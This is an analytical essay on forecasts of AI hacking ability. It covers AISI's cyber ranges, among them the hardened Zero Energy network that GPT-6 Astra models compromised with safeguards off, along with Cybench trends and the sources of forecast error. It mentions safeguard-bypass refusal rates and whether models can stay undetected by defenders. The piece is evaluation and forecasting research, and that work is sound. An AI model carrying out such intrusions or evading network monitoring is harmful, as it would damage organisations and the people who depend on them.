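A month later, AISI published higher figures for a model with the same name. It had tested a newer checkpoint, a version saved later in the model's development, so the two counts for The Last Ones, three and six, are both correct. The count of three also fits Epoch AI's finding that an early version of Mythos Preview was very close to GPT-5.5, which also completed three of ten. The Decoder's description of AISI's chart calls the OpenAI model GPT-5.5-Cyber, so that model's count may belong to a version adapted for security work.

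Ten attempts are too few for a precise comparison. A model that completes 45% of its attacks would succeed in three or fewer of ten attempts about 27% of the time and in six or more about 26% of the time, so the difference between three and six could be luck. The three successes on Cooling Tower are better evidence that the newer version was stronger, since no model had completed that range before.

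AISI also published two estimates of how long The Last Ones would take a human expert, 14 hours in the study and 20 in April. The difference is about half a doubling, or more than two months of progress at AISI's February 2026 rate.

By July, two other models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Mythos 5, could complete this kind of attack consistently. On 23 July, AISI and its American counterpart published a joint assessment of an open-weight model on the 32-step range. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that automated break-ins to weakly defended company networks are "no longer confined to a small set of closed models".

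AI systems still did less well in tests on less convenient networks. In June, *AgentCyberRange* reported that they were far from reliable at carrying out whole attacks. They missed less obvious ways in, struggled with long sequences of work after the first break-in, and got very different results from run to run.

### Zero Energy

AISI had said in April that undefended ranges would soon be too easy to show differences between the best models, and it set out to build harder ones. It spent five months designing, building and securing Zero Energy, its hardest range so far, again with SpecterOps. The NCSC helped review the security architecture, according to *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026).

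The range simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. It has three separately managed groups of Windows accounts and computers, for office work, administration and research. The defences include a dedicated workstation for administrators, signed or encrypted traffic inside the network, and endpoint protection (software that looks for malicious activity on each computer). AISI did not plant a route through these defences, so nobody knew in advance that one existed.

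Each model started on a computer connected to the network, with no login details for the company's systems. It had to gain administrative control of the research group and prove this by recovering a scrambled form of the main administrator's password. AISI gave the models this goal and no further guidance.

AISI published the results on 1 December 2026:

| Model | Runs solved | Median time to solve | Median cost |
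|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run ended early because of infrastructure problems (KBY Technologies, *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*, 2026). The much-quoted time of 5 hours and 18 minutes is from GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, which cost about $50.

A model that solves the range only 78% of the time would still succeed in all twelve runs about 5% of the time, but the difference from Sol is too large to be luck. The success rate on this range rose from zero to nearly 100% between two neighbouring models, Sol, released in July, and GPT-6 Astra, released in September.

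A bigger budget doesn't seem to be the main explanation. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens, so at least half of its solutions would have fitted within the 100 million AISI allowed on The Last Ones.

The models also worked in ways AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges. They formed hypotheses about the protected services, designed experiments to test them, combined what they learned from different systems, and built or repaired their own tools. They drew on cryptography and on detailed knowledge of operating systems and network protocols. The earlier ranges had planted routes, so they may never have required this kind of work, but Sol's failure suggests that the models had changed too.

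*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI said the results support OpenAI's critical rating for both Astra models. The results fill part of a gap in the earlier evidence for that rating, which came mostly from single products such as a browser, whereas Zero Energy required a complete attack on a hardened network.

### The limits of the result

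AISI ran the tests with the models' cyber safeguards off, so an ordinary customer would have had much more trouble. In OpenAI's own tests of attempts to bypass its safeguards, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests for forbidden help with hacking, and Sol refused 59%.

The most important limit is that no security team, human or AI, read the alerts or responded to them, although endpoint protection ran automatically. GPT-6.2 Astra typically had more than 15 hours to experiment, which is a long time to go unnoticed in a company that watches its network. The NCSC had found in March that the models of the time were noisy and fairly easy to detect, and *AgentCyberRange* also reports that they left warning signs when defences put them under pressure. AISI did not test whether the Astra models could stay hidden.

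A mistake in the router's settings also gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. It let them make their traffic look as if it came from inside the network, so they could reach protected services without first breaking into the outward-facing computers. This removed a stage of the attack. The range was still not easy, since Sol failed every time, presumably with the same router. Real networks contain such mistakes too, but the models with perfect scores might score lower on a corrected version of the range.

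AISI had to turn off a group of Windows security features, including one that protects passwords and other credentials, because they did not work well inside the simulation. The systems also lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards.

Some differences between Zero Energy and a real company could make it either easier or harder to attack. Zero Energy is small, has no real users and does not use cloud services, which most organisations now rely on for logins and security tools. The models therefore never had to deal with those tools, but they also could not exploit a careless employee or a forgotten old server, both of which many real companies have.

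AISI believes that better scaffolds, larger budgets or a human guide could have improved the results, and calls them "a floor, not a ceiling".

### How long AISI expected the range to last

Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, wrote on X, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer." Geo News' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Sky News the range had been expected to last until next year.

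By the minister's version, the miss looks small, because AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra between 10 and 13 November, seven weeks before 2027. But GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September, could also solve Zero Energy. If the range had been ready then, it would have been solved about four months before 2027. De Zoete's "a lot longer" suggests a bigger miss, but he gave no date, so its size is unknown. Both men described the expectation only after it had proved wrong.

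Neither came with a stated basis, but the timing suggests a plausible one. AISI began building its harder ranges after April, and a five-month build that was ready by 10 November must have started by early June. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were then among the best models available. They completed The Last Ones, which had a planted route and almost no defences, in about three to six of ten attempts. A network with good defences and no known way in must have seemed far too hard for AI models to people who had just watched those attempts.

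If the designers judged the difficulty by those models, they were judging it by abilities that were still growing. At AISI's February doubling time, the length of task that models can handle roughly doubles during a five-month build. From mid-April, it grows about 2.8-fold by mid-November and about 8-fold by mid-2027. Expecting the range to last until mid-2027 therefore makes sense only if Zero Energy is several times as long or as hard as The Last Ones. Checking this would require knowing how long the attack takes a human expert. Even then, the comparison would be rough, because a route that nobody has planted may be impossible to find however much time an expert has.

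The chain arithmetic also helps explain the surprise. One model's complete failure is weak evidence that the next will fail, because success on a long attack can rise very quickly once a model has mastered the hardest steps. If designers concluded from the spring models' partial success that their ranges would be safe for several years, or even one, they were assuming slower progress than models had made on earlier ranges. On Cooling Tower, the best run in the study by Folkerts and colleagues completed three of seven steps, and a model completed the whole range within months.

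Newer evidence also appeared before the first test. While Astra was still unreleased, OpenAI said it could not rule out a critical rating, and in September Irregular reported a sharp rise in ability from Sol to Astra. These announcements gave good reason, though not proof, to expect Zero Energy to be solved sooner.

### The NCSC's response

The NCSC published its own statement, by Peter Haigh, on the same day. As quoted by KBY Technologies, Haigh called the result "a significant step up in cyber capability" but warned against treating it as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. He thought it "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could break into some UK company networks, particularly those that do not meet the government's security standards. He expected such attacks to be detectable, but detection helps only if somebody is monitoring the network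 and responds in time.

The NCSC was less worried in May 2025, when it thought fully automated advanced attacks were unlikely before its forecast period ended in 2027. The two judgements do not quite contradict each other, since breaking into a poorly protected network may not take an advanced attack.

The NCSC also told organisations that any analysis of their cyber risk from 2025 or earlier is now likely to be out of date. Most of its practical advice was familiar: disconnecting systems from the internet if they do not need it, replacing old ones that nobody can update or monitor, and using stronger logins. But it asked for faster security updates on internet-facing systems, "within hours (rather than days)".

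In the same statement, the NCSC expects that comparable hacking ability will likely reach open-weight models during 2027, since they trail the best closed ones by four to six months, according to AISI's work. Counting from GPT-6 Astra's release, that lag would end between January and March, so the forecast leaves a good deal of room for delay. The lag may have been shorter on The Last Ones. If Woodward and Rogoyski are right about the July assessment, open models could carry out that kind of attack within about three and a half months of Mythos Preview's announcement.

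## How much each cause explains, and where forecasts were not too low

Meta's testers asked a model to exploit programs it could not run. Pimpale and colleagues relied on data from before reasoning models. AISI seems to have judged the difficulty of Zero Energy by what models could do at the time. These mistakes produce different kinds of error. A trend forecast can start from too low a level or assume that scores will rise too slowly.

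### Level errors and slope errors

On the log-odds scale, the simplest trend forecast is a straight line:

forecast = L + S · t,

where L is the starting score, S is the expected rise per year and t is the time in years. If the true line starts higher by e and rises faster by d, the forecast is too low by e + d · t. The level error, e, stays the same size however far ahead the forecaster looks, and one good measurement can correct it. The slope error, d · t, grows with time and returns after every correction.

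The two errors are hard to separate in practice. Pimpale and colleagues' high forecast for Cybench implies about 60% for November 2025, when Claude Opus 4.5 scored 82%. That is a miss of 1.13 in log-odds (it was 0.85 against their figure for January 2026). How it divides depends on which early score we compare with their line:

| Early score | Measured | Trend line at that date | Level error | Slope error by November 2025 |
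|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, October 2024, tested by Princeton | 20% | 19% | 0.04 | 1.09 |
| o1, around December 2024, tested by the US AI Safety Institute | 45% | 24% | 0.95 | 0.18 |

Almost the whole miss is slope error if we start from Princeton's plain run, but more than four fifths of it is level error if we start from the government's test of o1. The better starting point is whichever test was more like Anthropic's in November 2025. Anthropic gave its model a full set of security tools, which makes Princeton's run a weaker match. However, the government's 45% may have come from several attempts, while Anthropic's 82% did not.

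Outdated records are another source of level error. The version of the Cybench leaderboard cited in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) ranked OpenAI's o3-mini first, at 22.5%. The same paper put Claude Sonnet 4.5 at about 48%, after counting as failures the puzzles that Anthropic had left out. A forecaster who trusted that leaderboard would have started 1.16 too low in log-odds, more than the survey median's entire miss on Cybench.

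Misjudging the starting level can also make a forecast too high. The AI Futures Project found that AI was speeding up software research less than AI 2027 had predicted. The group now thinks this is mainly because its estimate for early 2025 was too high.

### What an elicitation gap does to a trend

The table shows an invented series of models. Their real ability, measured with the best possible elicitation, rises by 2 in log-odds each year. Most testers use ordinary elicitation and get lower scores.

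| Elicitation | Start | After one year | After two years | Rise per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 50% | 88% | 98% | 2.0 |
| Ordinary, gap stays at 1 | 27% | 73% | 95% | 2.0 |
| Ordinary, gap grows from 1 to 2 | 27% | 62% | 88% | 1.5 |

A constant gap between ordinary and better elicitation lowers every ordinary score by the same amount and doesn't change the slope. A forecaster who extends the trend in ordinary scores will predict the next one correctly, and will miss only when someone tests a model with better elicitation. After seeing one such result, the forecaster can raise the whole line. A constant gap therefore can't explain repeated misses by trend forecasts.

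A growing gap can make forecasts too low even after the forecaster corrects the starting level. In the last row, ordinary scores rise by only 1.5 a year, so a forecast that keeps that slope will be too low by another 0.5 each year.

AISI found that recent models gain the most from larger token budgets. This is evidence of a growing gap, at least for trends fitted to scores from small budgets.

But a growing gap cannot explain the jump in AISI's own time horizons in spring 2026. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were far above the trend with the same small token budget as the older models, even though that budget should have limited them more. The jump must have come mostly from improvements in the models.

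### A hindsight estimate for Cybench

Elicitation could explain much of why forecasts for Cybench in 2025 were too low. The following estimate is new and made in hindsight. Pimpale and colleagues published only the forecasts it starts from.

They also made a low and a high forecast for SWE-Bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. The step from low to high was their allowance for better elicitation. In log-odds, the two allowances were:

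SWE-Bench Verified, 54% to 87%: 1.90 − 0.16 = 1.74

Cybench, 55% to 66%: 0.66 − 0.20 = 0.46

Suppose the forecasters had assumed that Cybench, which few people had yet worked on, would soon receive as much attention as SWE-Bench. Adding 1.74 to the low Cybench forecast, in log-odds, gives 1.94, or 87%. The outcome was 82%, so the forecast would have been 5 points too high instead of 16 points too low. Taken literally, this larger allowance for attention explains one and a half times the miss, measured in log-odds.

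A smaller allowance works even better. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 33% on SWE-Bench in the forecasters' scaffold and 62% in the best public one, a gap of 1.2 in log-odds. Adding that gap to the low Cybench forecast gives 80%.

This is one case, and an allowance that fits is easy to find once the answer is known. The 1.74 was too large even for SWE-Bench, where the best score at the end of 2025 was 80.9%. The result also combines two changes, because Anthropic used both a newer model and a better set-up. Running Opus 4.5 in the forecasters' simple scaffold would separate their effects.

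The forecasters' predictions for other tests provide a partial check. The third test was RE-Bench, a set of seven open-ended machine-learning problems on which a score of 1 matches a human expert. The log-odds for RE-Bench below use the maximum score the forecasters assumed, 1.67.

| Test | Low forecast, January 2026 | High forecast, January 2026 | Best score at the end of 2025 | Excess over low forecast (log-odds) |
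|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified | 54% | 87% | 80.9% | 1.28 |
| Cybench | 55% | 66% | 82% | 1.32 |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | – | 1.13 | 0.99 |

The results beat all three low forecasts by similar amounts. Hacking looks exceptional only against the high forecasts, where the allowance for elicitation varied between tests. This pattern could mean that the forecasters allowed too little for elicitation on Cybench, but it fits equally well with models improving faster than expected at long tasks of every kind, so these three tests do not settle which explanation is right either.

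Tests of a single model show that elicitation can change scores enough to account for the forecast error. *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (2025) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 46% on 35 Cybench puzzles, while Anthropic reported 76.5% for the same model with ten attempts. The difference is 1.34 in log-odds, slightly more than the gap between the low forecast and the outcome. Some of this difference may be due to the choice of puzzles.

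Better elicitation was probably the largest cause of the Cybench miss. We can't estimate its share more exactly, because the slope calculation also explains nearly the whole miss if we start from Princeton's score. The two explanations overlap, since scores rise faster when testers improve their methods from year to year.

### Reasoning models, coding skill and the smaller causes

If progress really did speed up, reasoning models are the most plausible cause. Pimpale and colleagues' data came almost entirely from before these models were released, and AISI's shorter doubling time covers only the period since.

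Cybench scores are less clear about when the pace changed. Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* reports that scores rose from 10% in early 2024 to 82% in November 2025. Most models stayed below 25% through late 2024, and Irregular places the turning point in the second half of 2025, about a year after the first reasoning model.

Part of that turning point may be an artefact of plotting scores as percentages. A steady rise in log-odds from 10% to 82% would have put the best model at about 40% at the end of 2024. The survey organisers knew of a 35% score at that time, and the US government had measured 45%, so progress may have been fast and steady all along. But if Princeton's 20% is the right figure for October 2024, the pace more than doubled afterwards. The scores come from different test set-ups, so they are not enough on their own to date the change.

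Another possible cause is general coding skill, which models can use for hacking. But forecasts of coding and hacking missed in opposite directions, which suggests that hacking ability did not simply follow coding ability. The median respondent to the AI Digest survey expected nearly equal gains in log-odds, 1.06 on the coding test SWE-Bench Verified (counting from o3's score) and 1.11 on the hacking test Cybench. The actual gains were 0.51 on SWE-Bench Verified, about half the forecast, and 2.14 on Cybench, about twice the forecast.

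Coding skill may still have mattered. SWE-Bench Verified consists of fairly small repairs to Python programs, so a model could improve at longer tasks without scoring higher on it. Epoch AI notes that scores on the survey's benchmarks tend to rise together, perhaps because they depend on the same underlying ability. Spillover from coding helps explain why models got better at hacking, but not why they beat the forecasts.

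The remaining causes account for less:

- Saturation cannot have caused the 2025 miss, since the best models were far from the top of Cybench when people made their forecasts. It became a problem only in 2026.
- A shortage of models makes a fitted trend unreliable in both directions. It explains why the misses were large but gives no reason for them to be low.
- The belief that companies would hide high hacking scores affected only the survey. A curve fitted to past results contains no such belief, yet Pimpale and colleagues' curve was also too low.

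### Did forecasts keep coming in too low?

The record contains fewer independent failures than it first seems to. One score by Opus 4.5 resolved the survey question, tested the fitted curve and was the comparison for AI 2027. Mythos Preview then beat AISI's trend and Epoch AI's index at the same time, and GPT-6 Astra solved a range that AISI had expected to remain unsolved for longer. Three models from two companies account for most of the surprises. The two companies' successes are also related, because they use similar methods and learn from each other's products.

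The survey's other questions show no general habit of guessing low:

| Test | Best score at the time | Median forecast | Result | Miss (log-odds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | 1.03 too low |
| OSWorld, everyday computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 0.57 too low |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 24% (with o3) | 40% | 40.7% | 0.03 too low |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 71.7% (with o3) | 88% | 80.9% | 0.55 too high |
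| RE-Bench | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | – |

According to Epoch AI, respondents who were too optimistic about SWE-Bench argued that companies tune their models for it and that scores often climb quickly once they pass the middle of the scale. Epoch AI found these arguments broadly right and was puzzled that scores had not come closer to 90%. In its own tests, the models had together solved 87% of the problems, so a limit at 80% seemed unlikely.

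AI 2027 made the same mistake more severely when it predicted a score of 85% on SWE-Bench Verified by mid-2025. The best score was 74.5%. Its Cybench forecast was close, though probably a little low by its own rules. Dean also forecast that the leading Chinese company would reach 50% on Cybench in December 2025 and 90% a year later, which implies about 75% in June 2026. Around then, testers rated the Chinese model GLM 5.2 between two Claude models that had scored 82% and 93%. If that rating holds for Cybench, this forecast was also close or slightly low.

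Meserole (2026) gave a prominent defence of the forecasters in *The AI Security Landscape*, his written testimony to a US House subcommittee. He directs the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic and OpenAI. He argued that the hacking skills of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 followed a long-standing trend and "do not represent an unexpected jump in capability".

His main evidence was Pimpale and colleagues' forecast for SWE-Bench Verified. It predicted 87% for early 2026, when the leading models scored about 80%. The forecast was closer on timing. It expected scores to reach 90% around March 2026, and Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in early April, scored 93%. On Cybench, the same method predicted that scores would reach 90% ten months later than they did.

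That contrast weakens Meserole's argument that hacking was on trend. He relied on a software forecast and did not mention the same paper's hacking forecast, which was too low. Even on software, progress was uneven, with a rise from about 80% to 93%, or roughly 1.2 in log-odds, within a few months.

He also listed zero-days that AI had found: one in a 2024 competition, 15 by a Berkeley team in spring 2025 and about 20 by Google's Big Sleep that summer. These were good reasons to expect more discoveries, but they don't show that the thousands Mythos Preview found by April 2026 were on trend, because he cites no forecast of how fast the number would grow. His argument is strongest for vulnerability discovery, where the evidence of a jump was weak anyway, and weakest for exploit development.

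### Are we hearing only about the misses?

People write more about forecasts that fail in surprising ways than about those that were roughly right, or those that were too high because the predicted events didn't happen. A collection of well-known misses will therefore make forecasters look worse than they are.

The best protection is to use sets of predictions that were fixed in advance and then scored in full. The survey is one such set, but only two of its questions were about hacking. *AI 2027* provides a larger set, mostly about other subjects. *AI 2027 Tracker* follows 53 of its predictions and rates 14 as confirmed, ten as on track, three as ahead of schedule and four as behind. The other 22 are still emerging or not yet testable. By this count, events ran ahead of the scenario about as often as they fell behind it.

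Cotra, who came third in the survey, scored her own predictions for 2026 in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026). In January she had named five tasks that she gave AI an 80% chance each of managing by the end of the year, and five harder ones that she gave a 20% chance each. On those odds, AI would manage about five of the ten. By mid-August it had clearly managed two, a video game and the hardest problem of that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. She also counted a publishable mathematics paper as achieved in spirit. A simple story game was probably within reach, but AI was still nowhere near being able to organise a wedding.

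Cotra concluded that AI was reaching her milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. But she added that she had chosen tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which also tends to make them easier for AI. Hacking tests have the same bias. Success is easy to check when the goal is to find a hidden flag, so researchers measure the kind of hacking that suits AI best and write less about the kinds that are hard to score.

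Selection probably exaggerates how often hacking forecasts failed, but it does not account for the Cybench result, because the survey's organisers chose that question before anyone knew the answer.

### Forecasts of damage

Some forecasts about harm look too high. In *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, Halstead and Righetti (2026) surveyed cybersecurity experts and superforecasters (people with an unusually good forecasting record) about worms that destroy or encrypt data. Worms are programs that spread between computers by themselves.

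Respondents first had to assume that AI would not improve further. Even so, the median expert expected about $15 billion of worm damage in 2026, and the median superforecaster about $10 billion. Only two such worms since 2009 had caused at least $1 billion of damage. Halstead and Righetti estimated that WannaCry cost about $1 billion and NotPetya about $10 billion, which makes the historical average roughly $1 billion a year. They called the respondents' figures implausible.

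The way the question was asked seems to have caused much of the excess. Respondents gave a probability for each range of damage, and the median expert gave a 0.095% chance of a loss between $1 trillion and $10 trillion. If we assume a typical loss in that range is $3 trillion, that probability alone adds nearly $3 billion to the expected damage. When respondents instead estimated the chance that a single worm would cause at least $10 billion in damage, their answers implied expected damage of about $2.4 billion for experts and $1 billion for superforecasters.

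The survey also asked when AI would let a quarter of moderately skilled hackers develop "elite exploits", the kind that can power a major worm. The median expert said 2031 and the median superforecaster 2029. Halstead and Righetti now consider both dates conservative. The same small group, between 17 and 21 people in each round, may therefore have overestimated the damage and expected the ability to arrive too late. Both judgements are tentative, because one quiet year would be weak evidence about such rare disasters, and no model with Mythos Preview's skills was publicly available without safeguards when Halstead and Righetti wrote.

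A prediction by the security company CYFIRMA is a clearer candidate for an overestimate. In January 2026 it predicted that more than 90% of attacks would be fully automated. In July, CYFIRMA's *Crystal Ball Series* (2026) marked the prediction as validated, on the grounds that over 80% of attacks now involved AI "in some form". That figure would include an attack in which a criminal only used a chatbot to polish a fraudulent email, so it does not support the original prediction. CYFIRMA also sells protection, which gives it a commercial reason to expect many attacks.

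Broader forecasts of losses can't be scored yet. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert predicted that cybercrime losses reported to the FBI would reach $25 billion in 2026 if AI progress was slow, and $31 billion if it was rapid. Reported losses rose from $10.3 billion in 2022 to nearly $21 billion in 2025. At that growth rate, they would reach about $27 billion in 2026, so the slow-progress forecast is slightly below the trend. We would learn little about hacking skill even if a forecast proved accurate, because the respondents expected deepfakes and personalised messages to cause much of the increase.

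### Mathematics, biology and software

Forecasters have underestimated AI in other fields too, sometimes by more. In a 2022 tournament, 169 experts and superforecasters predicted AI's scores on three tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading, and when AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters gave the four actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts gave them 24.6%. For the Olympiad result, which came in July 2025, the figures were 2.3% and 8.6%.

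These forecasters were not pessimistic about technology in general. They expected machines to capture at least 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. They also expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to be much cheaper than it was.

The tournament's forecasts looked three years ahead, which is a long time in AI, so comparing them with one-year forecasts of Cybench is not fair. In the AI Digest survey, the same people forecast AI performance in mathematics and hacking over the same year, and their median forecast for mathematics was almost exactly right. Hacking was harder to forecast one year ahead, at least on these two tests.

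The biology forecasts were too low mainly because respondents underestimated what models could already do. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* covers 46 experts and 22 superforecasters. Most of them thought AI would not match a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems until after 2030. OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025, within months of the survey. Even very rapid progress could hardly have turned five years into a few months, so models must already have been much more capable than the respondents believed.

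Software provides a purer example of slope error. AI 2027's authors had assumed that METR's time horizon doubled every 5.5 months, but in April 2026 they shortened this to 4 months, according to FutureSearch. That change raises the growth expected over a year from 4.5-fold to eightfold.

A panel of experts assumed even slower growth that spring. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the panel knew that the 80% horizon was 1.5 hours in April 2026. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, which implies a doubling about every seven months. AISI had calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's data. At that pace, the horizon would reach 6 hours by the end of 2026 and 8 hours around February 2027. The median expert did not expect an even chance of reaching 8 hours until 2030.

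## Forecasting practices that would have done better

Forecasts of AI hacking ability were too low for several reasons, so no single change of method would have corrected them all. Some obvious remedies would have brought a forecast much closer to the result, but others would have made little difference. More careful wording alone might have increased the error in the best-known of these forecasts.

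### Saying how the test will be run

A question about a hacking score should specify the puzzles, the scaffold and tools, the token budget, the number of attempts and whose result will count. Binksmith and colleagues came close to this with the machine-learning test in their 2025 survey. They told respondents that the best score, 0.61, came from 128 attempts of 30 minutes each in a very simple scaffold, for about $1,300. Their Cybench question was looser and, according to the copy on Manifold, allowed any scaffold or other elicitation technique that gave the AI no systematic unfair advantage over people.

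Suppose the question had specified a single attempt per puzzle and given a matching baseline, such as the 20% that Princeton measured. If the median respondent had still expected a gain of 1.11 in log-odds, the forecast would have been 43%, almost twice as far below the actual 82% as the published 62% was. Exact wording makes clear what people are predicting, but it can't correct a belief that progress will be slow. It would have helped mainly afterwards, because nobody would have had to choose between Anthropic's three scores for the same model.

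Whether a forecast looks too high or too low can depend on whose results count. On Metaculus' *Virginia AI Security Initiative*, a page of forecasting questions, seven people expected the best score on SWE-Bench Verified to be 84.7% by the end of April 2026. The question resolved at 83%, which made the forecast slightly too high. But Mythos Preview had scored 93% that month, so the resolution presumably relied on a source that left it out. Counting that score would make the forecast too low by 0.88 in log-odds.

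In AISI's hacking tests, the time horizon grew sevenfold when AISI raised the token budget, so these tests fit poorly with Cotra's claim in Planned Obsolescence that the exact budget seldom matters. Her reason is that an AI usually either fails a task at any realistic budget or does it very cheaply. Where the budget does matter, she assumes that the AI may spend what a person would cost, which is a sensible default.

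Judgements about real attacks need the same treatment. A RAND Forecasting Initiative question on cyber operations is resolved using credible reporting, including by major news organisations. In May 2025, the NCSC could have asked whether a victim or a government would report, by the end of 2027, a break-in in which no person chose the target or approved the steps. The NCSC would then have had to decide in advance whether an accident during a company's own tests counts, which would have made the Hugging Face break-in much easier to score.

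The drawback of a precise question is that it can become impossible to resolve. OpenAI dropped persuasion as a category when it rewrote its risk framework in April 2025, so the survey could not resolve its question about persuasion.

### Forecasting the best score as well as the standard one

A forecaster can predict two scores, one for a plain scaffold that stays the same from year to year and one for the best result anyone will get. The difference between them is then also a forecast that others can check.

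Pimpale and colleagues did this, but their higher forecast allowed only for effort that people had already made. They expected models to reach 90% on Cybench in June 2027 with their simple scaffold, and in December 2026, six months earlier, with the best public methods. On SWE-Bench Verified, which many more teams had worked on, better methods moved the forecast date forward by 22 months, from January 2028 to March 2026.

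If the forecasters had assumed that Cybench would get as much attention as SWE-Bench, they could have subtracted 22 months from June 2027, which gives August 2025. The first published score above 90% came in February 2026, so the forecast would have been six months too early instead of ten months too late. The equivalent adjustment also gave a much closer forecast for the January 2026 score. This change would probably have helped the Cybench forecast more than any other a forecaster could have made using information available in early 2025.

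This practice requires guessing how hard other people will work on a test, and a guess borrowed from a different test may be badly wrong. It also requires more testing, because a forecaster with no well-elicited runs has no basis for the higher forecast.

### Extrapolating on a scale without a ceiling

Percentage scores flatten near 100%, and individual tests stop being useful within months or a few years. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) presents a scale that outlasts them. Epoch AI's general index uses this method, and the Cyber-ECI uses a modified form of it.

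They collected 1,324 scores, covering 179 models and 38 benchmarks, and excluded models with results on three or fewer benchmarks. As in the Cyber-ECI, each model gets a capability, and each benchmark gets a difficulty and a steepness. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty is predicted to score 50%. A computer starts with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every steepness at 1, then adjusts them all until the predicted scores are as close as possible to the real ones. A small penalty discourages extreme values.

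The scores alone don't determine the scale. The predictions stay the same if you add the same number to every capability and every difficulty, or if you stretch the scale and reduce the steepness to match. Ho and colleagues therefore gave one benchmark, a common-sense test called WinoGrande, a difficulty of 0 and a steepness of 1. On this scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60, GPT-4.5 has 2.09 and GPT-5 has 2.65.

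The calculation uses no dates, yet the best models fall roughly on a straight line when plotted against time. They gain 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67), and that yearly gain is about the distance from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5. Ho and colleagues extended the line to October 2028 and got a capability of about 4.4. They also converted capability into METR's time horizon for software and got 17 weeks (interval 2.6 to 30 weeks). They give the implied doubling time as around 5 months in the text, but the calculation in their footnote gives about 4.

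Using a scale with no upper limit would have done little to improve the 2025 Cybench forecasts, because the best score was then around 35%, far from the ceiling. Pimpale and colleagues had also used such a scale, the chatbot rating, and their forecasts were still too low.

A forecast on a scale without a ceiling can still be wrong if the pace changes. When Ho and colleagues tested their method by forecasting as if from September 2024, the forecast was slightly too low for the following year, probably because of reasoning models. They also found that a change of slope fits the data best in April 2024, when the pace rose from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. A forecaster who kept the old slope for a year after that would have been 0.34 units short, or about six months behind at the new pace.

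The index is more useful once models score close to the maximum on most tests, as in spring 2026, when Epoch AI used it to estimate the size of Mythos Preview's lead. But it reduces all ability to one number. Claude models do better than it predicts on programming and worse on a test that uses images, so a general index could easily misjudge hacking ability. Building an index also requires many scores on overlapping tests, and most of the demanding hacking tests have results for only a few models.

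### Re-estimating after each major release

The survey's respondents gave their Cybench forecasts by January 2025 and could not revise them. In September, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 60% of the puzzles on single attempts. If revisions had been allowed, respondents could have used that result to update their forecasts for the end of the year.

| Update made after Sonnet 4.5 | Forecast for December 2025 | Miss (points) |
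|---|---|---|
| None (original median) | 62% | 20 |
| New starting score, old pace of 1.11 log-odds a year | 66% | 16 |
| New starting score and new pace of 3.0 log-odds a year | 76% | 6 |

The new pace is inferred from Anthropic's ten-attempt scores. Updating the starting score alone would have removed only a fifth of the error, because the original forecast also assumed too slow a pace.

An updated forecast naturally looks better because it is made closer to the outcome. The latest estimate from nine forecasters on a Metaculus copy of the same question is 82.6%, almost exactly right. Forecasters who can revise as scores come in should get close eventually, so each estimate needs a date, and a fair comparison uses estimates made equally far ahead.

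Long-range forecasts need updating most. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected the best score on a set of hard programming problems to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, GPT-5.2 scored 33% on the problems from one calendar quarter. The problems change over time, so later scores may be lower, but anyone still planning around the 2030 figure would be using an outdated forecast.

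Forecasters risk overreacting to one unusual model. The AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) accounts for this risk when estimating how much AI speeds up coding. In surveys of Anthropic's staff, the speed-up rose from 1.25 times to 4 times in seven months, so the extra speed doubled about every two months. But Anthropic's Mythos model was above the company's long-term trend. Correcting for that lengthened the doubling time to about 3.5 months, and the forecasters settled on 5 months.

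### Giving an interval and scoring it

Published doubling times for hacking range from under five months to almost ten, and the newest models have beaten the faster trends. Suppose a forecaster thinks the true figure for the next year could be anywhere from 3 to 8 months. The horizon would then grow between 2.8 and 16 times in a year:

| Doubling time | Growth in a year | A 16-minute horizon after one year | After two years |
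|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 2.8 times | 45 minutes | 2.1 hours |
| 4.7 months | 5.9 times | 94 minutes | 9.2 hours |
| 3 months | 16 times | 4.3 hours | 68 hours |

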